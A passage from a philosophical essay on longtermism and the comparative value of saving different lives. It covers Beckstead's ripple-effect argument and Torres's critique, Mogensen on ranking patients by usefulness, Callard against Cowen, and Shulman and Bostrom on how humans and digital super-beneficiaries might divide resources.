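But his reasons don't fit his own theory very well. He distinguishes between speeding up development, which moves the world faster along the same path, and changing where the path leads. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have later, and Beckstead thinks the same is probably true of many other inventions. The extra output of a worker in a rich country looks mostly like a speed-up, but Beckstead's thesis is that the path's direction matters most. His examples of events that changed the direction include Jesus's death and Paul's letters, and neither man would have stood out for his economic productivity. Beckstead also says that no one knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary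 actions extend, or how positive they are, so the passage is a conjecture.

### Torres's criticism

The intellectual historian Émile P. Torres quoted the passage in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) and argued that it could be used to show that longtermism supports white supremacy. Rich countries have a larger share of white people than poor countries on average, so a rule that saves people in rich countries first would tend to favour white people. Torres uses “white supremacy” as some scholars of race do, to mean arrangements that preserve white people's advantages whether or not anyone intends them to, but most readers will take it as an accusation of conscious racism.

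Nothing in the passage supports such an accusation. Beckstead doesn't mention race. When he wrote it, he belonged to Giving What We Can, which then worked only on global poverty, and he was giving part of his graduate stipend to charities that help the very poor. These facts are evidence of his motives, but they don't show that his argument is sound.

The structural version of the charge is more serious. A rule can be free of prejudice and still direct help to people whose countries grew rich partly by ruling others. Wealth and race don't match exactly, since Japan and South Korea are rich too, but this barely weakens the objection that the rule rewards people for advantages they already have, many of which have an ugly history.

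Longtermists sometimes answer that they wouldn't give the money to patients in rich countries anyway, but would fund something like pandemic preparedness to benefit future people, who cannot vote or object to what we do to them. That is true of the fund, which would choose Project F over patients anywhere. But a hospital with one free bed can choose only among patients, and if E counts, the ranking of patients still follows.

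### The cost of saving a life

Saving a life usually costs far less in a poor country than in a rich one. Suppose it costs $5,000 in one and $5 million in the other. These figures and the effects on others in the table are invented.

| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years the survivor gains | 50 | 50 |
| Effects on others, in life-years | 10 | 100 |
| Value of saving one person | 60 | 150 |
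| People saved for $5 million | 1,000 | 1 |
| Value of spending $5 million | 60,000 | 150 |

Saving one person in the rich country does two and a half times as much good as saving one in the poor country, but the same money does 400 times as much good in the poor country. For the money to do equal good in both, saving one person in the rich country would have to do 1,000 times as much good as saving one in the poor country. With these figures, her effects on others would have to be worth 59,950 life-years. Even if saving her is "substantially more important", as claimed, the difference falls far short of this.

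Anyone who relies on the difference in cost concedes that the person in the rich country would come first if the costs were equal. Sometimes the costs are equal, as when a tourist from a rich country and a local labourer arrive at the same hospital and both need its last ventilator. Beckstead's "other things being equal" could therefore describe a choice that a doctor has to make.

The cost argument also depends on effects on others being fairly modest. In Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, spending on AI safety is about 40 trillion times as good as spending on bednets, and a ratio of 1,000 is tiny by comparison. Someone who believed that a particular sick engineer was likely to prevent a catastrophe might think it worth $5 million to save her. That would be a reason to save a few unusual people, but it would not justify preferring the average patient in a rich country.

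### Final and instrumental value

Utilitarians have another reply, which applies even when the costs are equal. They say that if the tourist comes first, it is because saving her has more instrumental value, and that her life has the same final value as the labourer's.

*The Mere Means Objection* (Chappell 2023) illustrates the distinction with a medical emergency. You have enough medicine to save either a pharmacist or two children, all of whom are close to death. Three other children are severely ill. If you save the pharmacist, she will make more medicine in time to save these three, so four people will live. If you save the two children, everyone else will die. Chappell thinks you should save the pharmacist.

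Frances Kamm objects that this kind of reasoning treats people "merely as means", because it decides against some people on the grounds that they are not means to the extra benefit. Chappell replies that utilitarians give the pharmacist no extra value as an end in herself. They save her because the three sick children also count. He accuses Kamm of giving those children less than equal weight.

To support this, he replaces the pharmacist with a machine. You can give the medicine to the two dying children or put it in a duplicator, which will make enough for the other three. Choosing the duplicator just saves more children and doesn't seem to treat anybody as a mere means. It is hard to see how also saving a pharmacist could make that choice worse.

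This is a good answer to the charge that usefulness raises a person's moral status. But it still implies that some people are more valuable to save than others, all things considered. If two people's lives have equal final value and one of them will do more for others, it must be better overall to save that person, unless doing so has some other downside.

The pharmacist is also an unusually favourable example for ranking people by their effects. She will save three particular children within hours, and they will die without her. The tourist's contribution is only an average inferred from her passport. The labourer may be less productive because nobody built a school in his village. If he loses the ventilator for that reason, he will die because of an earlier disadvantage. He could accept that nobody thinks he matters less than the tourist and still complain that this is unjust. His complaint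 is close to the structural version of Torres's charge, and distinguishing final from instrumental value doesn't answer it.

### Reasons to ignore usefulness

Chappell argues on utilitarian grounds that emergency doctors should not judge the social value of their patients. Their judgments would be unreliable and distorted by biases about privilege and social status. An official policy of ranking patients could also stigmatise people and undermine social solidarity. He thinks the policy's minor benefits are unlikely to outweigh these harms, so utilitarians can support the ordinary rules of medical ethics.

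A policy of saving the most productive people could also entrench inequality. If an aid agency always helps first in whichever of two regions has the higher output per worker, the survivors there go back to work and pay taxes, and the richer region pulls further ahead. The next year's figures then support the policy even more strongly. After twenty years, the agency's own decisions may have caused much of the gap it cites to justify the policy, even though nobody at the agency disliked the poorer region. If the gap makes the country less stable, the policy may even be bad for the distant future.

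People who defend equal treatment in this way concede that their argument depends on a forecast. If doctors could judge usefulness accurately, and the public never found out or didn't mind, this reason for treating patients equally would disappear. The forecast also depends on the benefits of ranking being minor, which is plausible if E includes only a patient's next few years of work. But the benefits might be enormous if E includes the whole future of humanity.

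The harms might too, since stigma and resentment also have ripple effects. Each side of the comparison then includes a vast quantity that can't be measured, so it seems reasonable to leave both quantities out and treat patients according to need. Beckstead allows for something like this, saying that aiming for predictable benefits to people alive today may often be better advice than aiming to benefit future generations, just as a financial trader may earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every trade.

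### Happier lives

Another argument for putting people in rich countries first doesn't depend on E. If people in poor countries have harder lives on average, a person saved there may go on to experience less welfare. Saving someone in a rich country would then add more welfare to the world, even if neither survivor ever affected anyone else.

Suppose one patient lives in a rich country and another in a poor one, and each would gain 50 years if saved. If each year in the rich country is 1.2 times as good as a typical human year, saving the first patient is worth 60 life-years. If each year in the poor country is 0.8 times as good, saving the second is worth 40. The difference belongs in b, the benefit to the patient herself. Both patients have the same status multiplier and the same welfare capacity, since the second could enjoy life just as much in better circumstances.

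The instrumental reply does not work for the welfare argument. A utilitarian could tell the two children who lost the medicine that their lives were worth as much as the pharmacist's and that only the effects on others differed. Nobody who accepts the welfare argument can say this to the poorer patient, because the argument implies that his own future contains less of what makes life good. Chappell concedes in a note that if the pharmacist has fewer years left than the children, the intrinsic value of her future life may be lower, although her interests still get equal weight. The note concerns length of life, but a utilitarian would have to treat happiness in the same way.

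This is still value inequality rather than a hierarchy of moral worth, because equal interests count equally and the patients have unequal amounts at stake. But a human who lost out to a super-beneficiary would be given the same explanation, and many people will find it no more acceptable here. The argument also applies within a single country, where it would put a cheerful patient ahead of an equally ill patient with lifelong depression. Most people would be appalled if a hospital did this.

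The factual premise is also open to doubt. An average difference between two countries is poor evidence about two particular patients. And if a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, a farmer with a hard life who wants to live as strongly as a banker does may lose just as much by dying. Hardship also gives donors a reason to help the farmer first in most other ways, because $1,000 that would hardly change the banker's year could pay for the farmer's children to go to school.

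The welfare argument would rarely change what a charity does. In the example, it favours the richer patient by 1.5 to 1, which is tiny compared with a thousandfold difference in cost. Ripple effects have no such obvious limit. But the welfare argument is harder for the poorer patient to accept, because it concerns the value of his own life to him.

### Arkady and Baruq

People also dislike ranking patients by usefulness when everyone involved lives in the same country. Mogensen (2019), in *Meaning, medicine and merit*, asks what is wrong with it. His main example is a policy under which Britain's National Health Service (NHS) would consider social usefulness alongside need and cost, if only to break ties. He cites a survey by John McKie and Jeff Richardson in which 87% of respondents strongly disagreed with giving people who contribute more to society higher priority in public health services.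 An earlier study by Linda Skitka and Philip Tetlock found milder disapproval, with an average rating of −2.18 on a scale from −8 (extremely inappropriate) to +8 (extremely appropriate).

Mogensen considers five theories that are egalitarian in some sense and finds that none of them clearly implies that such a policy is wrong, even though the natural explanation of why it seems wrong is that it violates equality.

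Utilitarianism supports the policy even though it counts everyone's welfare equally. Suppose a doctor can treat either Arkady or Baruq, and each would benefit by the same amount. Treating Arkady would also help Cathy and Desmond, whereas treating Baruq would help nobody else. Mogensen suggests that if the doctor tosses a coin, she acts as if Cathy's and Desmond's welfare had no importance.

Other egalitarians care about how equally people share the benefits. They may worry that useful people are often well off already. To test this, Mogensen supposes that Arkady starts at 4, Baruq at 2, and Cathy and Desmond at 0, on whatever scale egalitarians think matters. The treatment raises the patient who receives it by 2. Treating Arkady also raises Cathy and Desmond to 1 each.

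| | Arkady | Baruq | Cathy | Desmond | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat Arkady | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Treat Baruq | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The Gini coefficient is a common measure of inequality that equals 0 when everyone has the same amount. To calculate it, we add up the differences between every pair of people, then divide by the number of people times the total amount they have:

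Treat Arkady: (4 + 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 0) / (4 × 10) = 16/40 = 0.40

Treat Baruq: (0 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 0) / (4 × 8) = 16/32 = 0.50

Treating Arkady doubles the gap between him and Baruq but makes the group as a whole more equal. A health service could produce a similar result by treating high earners first and spending the extra tax revenue on the poorest.

This conclusion depends on the choice of measure. The differences add up to 16 in both cases, so treating Arkady gives a lower Gini coefficient only because the four people then have more in total. Variance, another standard measure, is 4.25 if the doctor treats Arkady and 4 if she treats Baruq, so by this measure treating Baruq leaves them slightly more equal. But Mogensen needs only to show that ranking by usefulness doesn't always make a society less equal, and the example shows this on at least one reasonable measure. Treating Arkady is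 also the only way to help the two people who have least.

Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that come from luck rather than from people's choices. They might point out that the opportunity to become a top surgeon depends largely on accidents of birth. If they want to reduce the overall influence of luck, the same table applies, because we can suppose that luck caused all the inequalities in it. They might instead propose a rule against ever distributing treatment according to traits that people have by luck. But a coin toss also leaves the outcome to luck, and most people don't find it inegalitarian. They can't reply that a coin is fair when the reasons on each side are equally strong, because Cathy and Desmond's stake may make one side's reasons stronger.

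Michael Walzer holds that each social good has its own proper standard of distribution, so political office should not go to the highest bidder and medicine should go to those who need it. Mogensen replies that something other than need has to decide between patients whose needs are equal, and that people accept lotteries for this purpose. Some philosophers defend lotteries by saying that a chance of treatment partly satisfies each patient's claim. Mogensen doubts this, because a defendant who loses a coin toss for a fair trial has not had his right to one partly satisfied. A health service would also still be using medicine for the sake of health if it counted only the health benefits that patients bring to others, for example by treating surgeons first so that they can return to operating.

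The last theory, relational egalitarianism, holds that equality is about how citizens treat one another. Its supporters could say that ranking by usefulness turns some patients into second-class citizens. Mogensen sees some truth in this, but thinks it needs a deeper explanation. If two people run a market stall and one pockets all the profits, she fails to treat her partner as an equal. This is unjust because she took more than her fair share, but the patients' case lacks an explanation of this kind.

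### What a policy can express

Mogensen then points out an exception. If a man tells you that you are beneath him, the message itself is the wrong, and no deeper wrong has to explain why he has failed to treat you as an equal. Mogensen concludes that the best egalitarian objection to ranking patients by usefulness is of the same kind. He calls it a semiotic objection, meaning that it concerns what the practice expresses.

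Mogensen argues that a practice can take on the meaning of a better-known one it resembles, so the policy can convey this message even if its designers don't intend it. Suppose a cartoonist draws Britain's finance minister as a monster, and the picture looks like Goya's painting of Saturn devouring his son. It will depict the government as eating its own young, even if the cartoonist never intended the likeness. Mogensen also cites Deborah Hellman's view that racial profiling conveys something demeaning about black Americans, even when police officers rely on accurate statistics and have no prejudice, because it recalls familiar stereotypes about race and crime.

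He thinks two features of British society produce the message in health care. First, NHS treatment is part of what citizens can claim from each other as equals. Aneurin Bevan, the chief architect of the NHS, refused to charge better-off patients because he feared this would create a two-standard service. Second, many people believe in meritocracy, the view that talented and productive people deserve more. A policy that put useful patients first would look like a reward for merit, and so would suggest that some citizens deserve medical care more than others.

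McKie and Richardson's survey offers some support for this. Only 39.2% of respondents strongly disagreed with giving priority to parents of young children, compared with 87% for people who contribute more to society. Parents are useful to others too, but people don't usually regard having a child as a sign of talent or hard work, so Mogensen would expect less opposition. A simpler possible explanation is that respondents thought of the children, whose needs are easy to imagine, whereas "contributing to society" is vague. A better test would compare attitudes to surgeons with attitudes to people who look after a disabled relative without pay.

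Mogensen describes semiotic objections as powerful because people's sense of their own status affects their self-respect, happiness and even health. He also describes them as flimsy, since the only thing wrong with the practice, on these objections, is its current meaning. If a practice is otherwise beneficial, the obvious solution is to change what it means. He would not want Britons to stop thinking of health care as something every citizen has a claim to, but he would be glad if meritocratic ideals lost some of their influence. He doesn't try to settle whether the benefits of ranking patients would outweigh the insult.

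### Private donors

If the objection depends on a particular social setting, it may not apply elsewhere. Mogensen concludes that private donors arguably do nothing objectionable when they consider how useful the people they help will be to others. A donor might pay to treat parasitic worms in India rather than in sub-Saharan Africa, because India's faster economic growth would turn the extra work of healthy people into more wealth over time. A donor choosing among students who need loans might prefer a future doctor to a student of English.

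Few people would mind the choice of student. They might feel uneasy if the donor used the same reasoning to decide which of the two should live, but Mogensen gives this feeling little weight. He thinks people tend to apply meanings from one setting to others where they don't belong, like a Western traveller who is disturbed to see swastikas on a Buddhist temple in Korea. By contrast, Kamm's objection that the practice treats people merely as means would, if correct, apply to donors as much as to governments. Mogensen rejects it because treating someone as a *mere* means involves behaving almost as if they were an object without sense or reason, and rationing by usefulness doesn't require that.

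Mogensen's own theory gives donors some reason to worry, however. He says that donors and recipients in different countries have no shared social setting in which a failure to meet health needs conveys anything about a person's status. But people in many countries know the history of empires that openly valued lives according to race. A donor in London who saved people in rich countries first, because they were more productive, would be doing something similar. Torres's criticism shows that at least one reader has noticed the resemblance. Mogensen also accepts that an interpreter can give a practice a derogatory meaning for the first time by pointing out such likenesses. The semiotic objection might therefore apply to Beckstead's ranking, at least if donors announced that they were following it. The objection would show that the policy was insulting, but not that Beckstead was wrong about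 the ripple effects.

### Callard's objection to a common scale

All these arguments assume that the value of saving one person can be greater than, less than or equal to the value of saving another. The philosopher Agnes Callard rejects this assumption in her exchange with the economist Tyler Cowen about his book *Stubborn Attachments*.

Cowen's opening essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* defends economic growth as a moral priority, within limits set by absolute human rights. Growth compounds, so if a country grows two percentage points faster each year, its income after 55.5 years will be three times what it would otherwise have been. He adds that a large benefit doesn't become less important just because it is far away. His argument is close to Beckstead's idea of ripple effects, though Cowen calls himself a pluralist, not a utilitarian.

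In the book, Cowen also argues for spending less on saving the lives of the elderly. Nobody should pay $1 million to repair a house that would cost $500,000 to rebuild. Similarly, he thinks we should hesitate to spend $4 million on saving one human being when we could get a new one for $10,000. The new life would make up for some of the lost value, at least in terms of utility.

Following Kant, Callard argues in Cato Unbound's *When Economics Fails* (2019) that people cannot replace one another as houses can, because they have a dignity and not a price. She says that a new baby is in no sense a substitute for a loved one who has just died. Cowen had pointed out that the loss of a civilisation is less tragic if another arises in its place, and inferred that replaceability counts for something. Callard replies that the rise of a second civilisation can be good without making up for the loss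 of the first.

*Human Lives Have Intrinsic Worth*, published in Cato Unbound, separates the claim that society should spend less on medical care for people with few years left to live from the claim that their lives are worth less. Cowen bases the first claim on the second, so if the second is false he needs another argument, which the essay accepts may exist. The essay also suggests that Cowen may regard human dignity only as a useful thing for the public to believe in. Policymakers who encouraged that belief while ignoring dignity in their calculations would be spreading propaganda. Someone who secretly ranks patients by usefulness, and treats them equally only because a public ranking would cause trouble, could be accused of much the same thing.

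Cowen responds in Cato Unbound's *We Have Lost Our Way in a Fundamental Manner* (2019) that if lives are not commensurable, nobody can meaningfully rank different states of society, and if they are, economic growth again determines the ranking. Governments have to choose, and he considers it an evasion to say that there is no basis for comparison.

If Callard is right, the formula fails whatever the value of E. Multiplying one person's gain by N, or adding it to other people's gains, makes sense only if their lives can be placed on the same scale. Callard's objection therefore applies to both the fund's comparison of Projects P and F and Beckstead's comparison of rich and poor countries. It also challenges the assumption that new lives in the far future could compensate for the deaths of 2,000 patients today.

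But Cowen overstates what follows if lives have no common scale. It would still be better to save the pharmacist and three children than to save the pharmacist alone, because nobody is worse off. Comparisons become difficult when different people survive, for example when the alternative is to save two other children. Someone who agrees with Callard needs a way to decide these cases without measuring anyone's worth. A coin toss would do for the tourist and the labourer at the hospital. It is much less attractive if the same money could save either one patient in a rich country or a thousand in a poor one. Callard would then need to explain why the thousand should get only an even chance.

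## Dividing wealth between humans and beings with stronger claims

People can divide money, energy and land, unlike a ventilator. This should help a human competing with a super-beneficiary, since she can lose most of the resources and still live well on the rest. How much she keeps depends on the rule for division and on what each party gains from one more unit.

### Why utilitarians usually favour equality

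Utilitarians care only about total well-being, but they usually want to spread wealth because people gain less from an extra dollar the richer they are. Schmidt and Juijn (2023) review the evidence in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by about 0.3 points, whatever the starting income. This relationship is logarithmic, so going from $10,000 to $20,000 helps as much as going from $80,000 to $160,000. If a government took $10,000 from a household with $160,000 and gave it to one with $10,000, the richer household would lose about 0.03 points and the poorer one would gain 0.3.

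This argument supports spreading dollars, not well-being itself. *The Equality Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) compares a society of 1,000 people who all have a well-being of 45 with one where 500 people have 80 and 500 have 20. Utilitarians prefer the unequal society because its total well-being is 50,000 instead of 45,000. Many people find this hard to accept, perhaps because they treat units of well-being like dollars, even though a unit of well-being is by definition worth the same to everyone.

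MacAskill and colleagues then translate the example into money. Everyone in the equal society gets $13,500, while half the people in the unequal society get $10,000 and the other half get $50,000. The utilitarian choice looks more reasonable in these terms, but the unequal society also has more than twice as much money. These figures depend on how fast the returns to money fall. With the logarithmic relationship, people in the equal society would get nearly $20,000 each.

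### Dividing 100 units

A digital mind may not have diminishing returns from wealth. It can spend extra money on running faster, and Shulman and Bostrom expect twice the money to buy roughly twice as many years of experience until speeds approach the limits of technology. Even if each mind's returns fell, the same money could pay for more minds. People who see no moral reason to create happy beings can discount the extra minds but still have to count the extra years, because those go to a mind that already exists.

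Suppose one of the patients from Project P has recovered, and she and a digital mind have to share 100 units of resources. Her well-being is ten times the square root of her share, so 25 units give her a well-being of 50 and all 100 units give her 100. The digital mind gains 2 points of well-being from every unit. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the case.

| Rule | Units for her | Units for the mind | Her well-being | The mind's well-being | Total |
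|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 6.25 | 93.75 | 25 | 187.5 | 212.5 |
| Prioritarian | 33.3 | 66.7 | 57.7 | 133.3 | 191.1 |
| Egalitarian about resources | 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 100 | 170.7 |
| Egalitarian about well-being | 61 | 39 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 156.2 |

The utilitarian stops giving her wealth at 6.25 units because any further unit would benefit the mind more than it would benefit her. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off. The prioritarian in the table counts a small gain half as much if it goes to someone with twice the well-being. Egalitarians object to inequality itself, but they disagree about what people should have equal amounts of, just as the measures of inequality gave conflicting results in Mogensen's example of Arkady and Baruq.

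Suppose the mind gets 200 from every unit instead of 2. The utilitarian leaves her less than a thousandth of a unit. The egalitarian about well-being gives her 99.5 units, because the mind can match her well-being with the remaining half unit. The prioritarian still gives her a third of the units, since the mind's gains are 100 times larger but count for a hundredth as much. This depends on the exact weighting. A milder prioritarian, who adds up the square roots of their well-being, gives her 21 units in the original case and about 1 when the mind gets 200 per unit.

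The utilitarian might also leave her nothing. If she needs at least 10 units to survive and the mind gets 4 from each unit, those 10 units would add 31.6 to the total if she got them and 40 if the mind did. Shulman and Bostrom say that, if everyone complied, a simple utilitarian would transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. Many non-utilitarians would consider it generous to give away your own property in this way but wrong to give away other people's.

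Egalitarians have a problem too, because a strict egalitarian has to see something good in destroying some of the mind's resources when this makes the two more equal, even if it helps nobody. Most egalitarians therefore care about the total as well, and would give her a share between the utilitarian's 6.25 and the strict egalitarian's 61. Prioritarians avoid the problem, because on their view a loss that helps nobody is never an improvement.

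Utilitarians can also appeal to what the parties would choose. In an example from *The Equality Objection*, Abel and Beth can each have a well-being of 45, or toss a coin that gives one of them 80 and the other 20. Both prefer the toss, which gives each an average of 50, so an egalitarian who forbids it goes against both their wishes. The recovered patient has no such reason to gamble, because only the mind can reach 187.5 and no coin toss will turn her into the mind. The economist John Harsanyi proved a more general theorem that supports maximising a weighted sum of everyone's utility, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that it doesn't determine the weights. These could reflect each party's bargaining power, which would protect humans for as long as they were powerful, but Shulman and Bostrom think this comes dangerously close to "might makes right".

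### Basic income and votes

Much less demanding principles also create problems. Many people propose a universal basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Competition from cheap digital minds could push wages down to the cost of running a machine. That may be too little for a human to live on, so humans would badly need the payments.

Suppose a country of ten million people spends $120 billion a year to give each person a basic income of $12,000. A human needs $6,000 a year to survive and a digital mind needs $50, the same 120-to-1 ratio as in the earlier energy example. The country then splits the same budget equally among its people and 10,000 digital minds, whose number doubles every month. After ten months there are slightly more minds than humans, and each payment falls below the $6,000 a human needs. After eighteen months it is below even the $50 a digital mind needs. The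 payments also help finance the copying, since any payment large enough to keep one human alive will run 120 minds.

The country could instead spend the money where it does the most good. That would be worse for humans, because $50 feeds a human for three days but keeps a digital mind running for a year.

The minds could make these claims out of need rather than greed. Owners might delete a mind as soon as a better version came out, so a mature mind that could live for centuries might expect to last only a few weeks unless someone paid to keep it running. Dying young is a great loss for a being that could have lived long. Shulman and Bostrom see two ways to protect the humans. The country could favour them over minds with at least equal moral status and greater need, or it could restrict copying, although similar restrictions on human parents would violate their reproductive freedom.

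Voting raises the same problem. A single mind has to double only 24 times before its copies outnumber ten million human voters. A majority that large could rewrite the rules on taxes, benefits and property, including any that protected humans.

### Whether limits on copying discriminate

Shulman and Bostrom take two tests for such rules from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination makes the same claim about two beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Together, the principles imply that if engineers made a perfect software copy of the recovered patient's mind, the copy would have the same status multiplier as the patient.

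Limits on copying can satisfy these principles too easily. The principles cover only beings with the same functionality, and a mind that can copy itself in seconds arguably differs in functionality from a woman who can't. They also don't specify what beings of equal status may do. Shulman and Bostrom therefore ask whether we would accept the same limits on humans who had those abilities.

If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, a few enthusiasts could bankrupt any welfare system. Governments would probably make parents deposit enough money to support each child, or they would issue a limited number of permits. If people could also duplicate themselves before an election, the law might make each person share a single vote with their duplicates.

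A law banning digital minds from copying themselves would fail this comparison if humans with the machine were still allowed to use it. A law requiring a deposit from anyone who creates a dependant would pass. It would rarely affect humans as they are now, but few people would call a limit on aircraft noise discriminatory just because it affects only people with aircraft. The aircraft analogy is imperfect, because having descendants matters more to most people than flying.

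A rule that makes copies share one vote is harder to defend. Suppose a thousand copies live separately for years and come to disagree about politics. Each still has only a thousandth of a vote, while a mind of the same design built from scratch has a whole vote. The only relevant difference is how they came into existence, so if equal moral status entitles a being to an equal vote, the rule violates the ontogeny principle. Identical twins begin as one embryo, yet each gets a full vote. A supporter could answer that people might make copies to win an election, which nobody does with twins, but the copies didn't choose their origin any more than twins did.

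Deposits and permits are fairer because they restrict the creator instead of the beings it creates. But they don't settle what should happen to illegally made copies. A government would have to either support these copies and let them vote, which rewards the offender, or penalise them for something they didn't do.

### Three ways to divide the future

In the long run there may be far more to divide. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for a future in which digital minds have made the world enormously rich:

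- **Policy A** gives all resources to humans.
- **Policy B** gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
- **Policy C** gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that C is about 99.99% as good as B for a utilitarian. The sacrifice may be larger than that percentage suggests. If the future could hold the 100 trillion lives at stake in Project F, 0.01% of it would be ten billion lives, and a utilitarian who was free to choose would still choose B. Shulman and Bostrom recommend C partly because neither side can be sure of getting its way or of having the right moral theory, and because a compromise could prevent conflict.

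They also suggest that C may be more than 90% as good for humans as A. They don't give a calculation, but it is easy to test the claim. Suppose total wealth grows a trillionfold, the number of humans stays the same, and human well-being rises by one point each time human wealth grows tenfold. Under Policy A, human wealth grows by a factor of 10¹², which adds 12 points. Under Policy C, humans have a ten-thousandth of that, so their wealth grows by a factor of 10⁸ and they gain 8 points:

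8 / 12 ≈ 67%.

More generally, if total wealth grows by a factor of 10ᵍ, Policy C gives humans (g − 4)/g of the gain they would get from Policy A.

| Growth in total wealth | Human gain under A | Human gain under C | C as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 10⁶ | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 10¹² | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| 10²⁰ | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 10⁴⁰ | 40 | 36 | 90% |

On this curve, the 90% figure requires wealth to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰. If wealth grew only by a factor of 10⁴, humans would be no better off under C than they are today.

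But the logarithmic curve may not hold over such a range. A trillionfold increase is about forty doublings, which at 0.3 points each would raise life satisfaction by 12 points on a ten-point scale. Schmidt and Juijn cite research by Richard Layard and colleagues in which the value of extra income falls faster than a logarithmic curve implies. If it falls fast enough for human well-being to level off, Policy C could be well over 99% as good for humans as A. On the other hand, some humans might use technology to become super-beneficiaries. If their well-being then rose in proportion to their wealth, C would give them only 0.01% of the well-being they could have had under A.

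The 90% claim is therefore plausible if human well-being levels off, but not if it keeps rising with the logarithm of wealth. A different division would make it less important to know which is right. If humans got 9% instead of 0.01%, with trillionfold growth and the logarithmic curve, they would get 91% of the gain from A, and the outcome would have 91% of the value of B on a utilitarian view.

Even at 67%, Policy C may be a good deal for humans. If the alternative is a struggle that ends in A or B, they should prefer C unless they have more than a 67% chance of winning. This counts B as neither a gain nor a loss, which understates how bad it is for humans, who would lose everything they have now.

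The agreement would also have to last after digital minds became far more numerous and capable than humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. This may seem manipulative, since many people would object if parents genetically engineered their children to respect the property of the old. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's genes alone. They add that an engineered child might suffer from conflicting desires, which a well-designed digital mind might not have. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because a programmer who has to choose a mind's preferences can still choose them selfishly.

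### Whether inequality today harms the future

For now all the rich are human, and long-term effects could count for or against their wealth. Beckstead suggested that, because of ripple effects, saving lives in rich countries might do more for the future than saving lives in poor countries. Schmidt and Juijn start from a similar concern for the future and reach a more egalitarian conclusion, but they ask a different question, which is whether somewhat less income inequality within rich countries would increase total human well-being over the next 50 years, the next 500 to 1,000 years, and the whole future.

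Over the next 50 years, the main argument for less inequality is that an extra dollar benefits people less the richer they are. Several studies also find that people in more unequal developed countries are less satisfied with their lives, even when households have the same income. One study attributes this effect among poorer people to a sense of unfairness and a lack of trust.

Over centuries, Cowen's argument for economic growth could reverse the conclusion, because redistribution might weaken people's incentives to work and invest. But inequality can also slow growth, for example if poor families can't afford education. Schmidt and Juijn rely most on a 2014 study of OECD countries by Federico Cingano, in which a fall of 0.01 in the Gini coefficient was associated with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year. The gap between the poorest 40% of households and everyone else mattered,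 but gains by the very rich made no difference. Other studies disagree about whether inequality helps or harms growth, so Schmidt and Juijn conclude only that harm is more likely.

Over the whole future, they argue that inequality probably increases the risk of extinction or of some other permanent disaster. They describe several ways in which this could happen:

- **Climate.** In rich countries, greater inequality has recently gone with higher carbon emissions, perhaps because people work longer hours and compete to display their wealth.
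- **Institutions.** Wealthy groups can gain control of public institutions and use them for their own short-term benefit.
- **Trust.** People who distrust each other and their government are less willing to pay for public goods, including protection against disasters.
- **Conflict.** Inequality may divide societies politically, and conflict makes nuclear war and arms races in dangerous technologies more likely.
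- **Norms.** Equal societies may encourage people to cooperate and to care about foreigners and future generations.

Growth is the mechanism they are least sure about, since it could help to pay for safety or bring dangerous technologies sooner.

Most of this evidence is correlational. Political polarisation in the US House of Representatives has a correlation of up to 0.95 with income inequality, but any two things that rise over the same decades will be strongly correlated. More equal countries also have fewer deaths in natural disasters, which is weak evidence about a disaster that could end humanity. Schmidt and Juijn call their long-term argument speculative, and they don't estimate how large the effects are or claim that reducing inequality is the best way to protect the future.

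Because the stakes are so large, even a weak argument matters to the fund. Suppose the fund thinks a campaign for a fairer tax system has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected gain is (0.6 − 0.4) × 5 million = 1 million life-years, ten times the value of Project P. If the probabilities were reversed, the campaign would have an expected loss of 1 million life-years.

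Schmidt and Juijn argue that countries could reduce income inequality considerably and still have enough rich donors to fund research on extinction risk. They are responding to the objection that large fortunes are good for the future because rich donors pay for much of this research. They also doubt that the rich as a group would use political influence to protect distant generations, since the oil, gas and arms industries lobby mostly for short-term interests.

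### Whether rich donors have too much say

A person could accept every calculation so far and still object that a few billionaires decide which calculations to act on. This objection is about power, so it would apply even if the donors had chosen the right projects. Cremer and Kemp (2024) raise it about research on existential risk in *Democratising Risk*. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million and had a seat on the advisory board of a Cambridge research centre. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had granted $196 million for work on risks from AI.

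Cremer and Kemp think the field relies too heavily on the "techno-utopian approach", which combines strong longtermism, total utilitarianism and the belief that moving beyond human biology has value. They accept that an unpopular view can be correct, but they think it is dangerous to let a small, unrepresentative group take risks for everybody. They propose citizens' assemblies and a more diverse group of researchers, arguing that humanity's survival is a communal project and that diverse groups make better judgments than homogeneous ones. They also see democracy as a safeguard, because ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia.

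Cremer has separately proposed that the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, should decide collectively what to fund. The forum post *The EA community does not own its donors’ money* argues that the movement has no claim on its donors' money, that the foundation's staff know far more about the subject than a randomly chosen panel would, and that demands for control could drive donors away.

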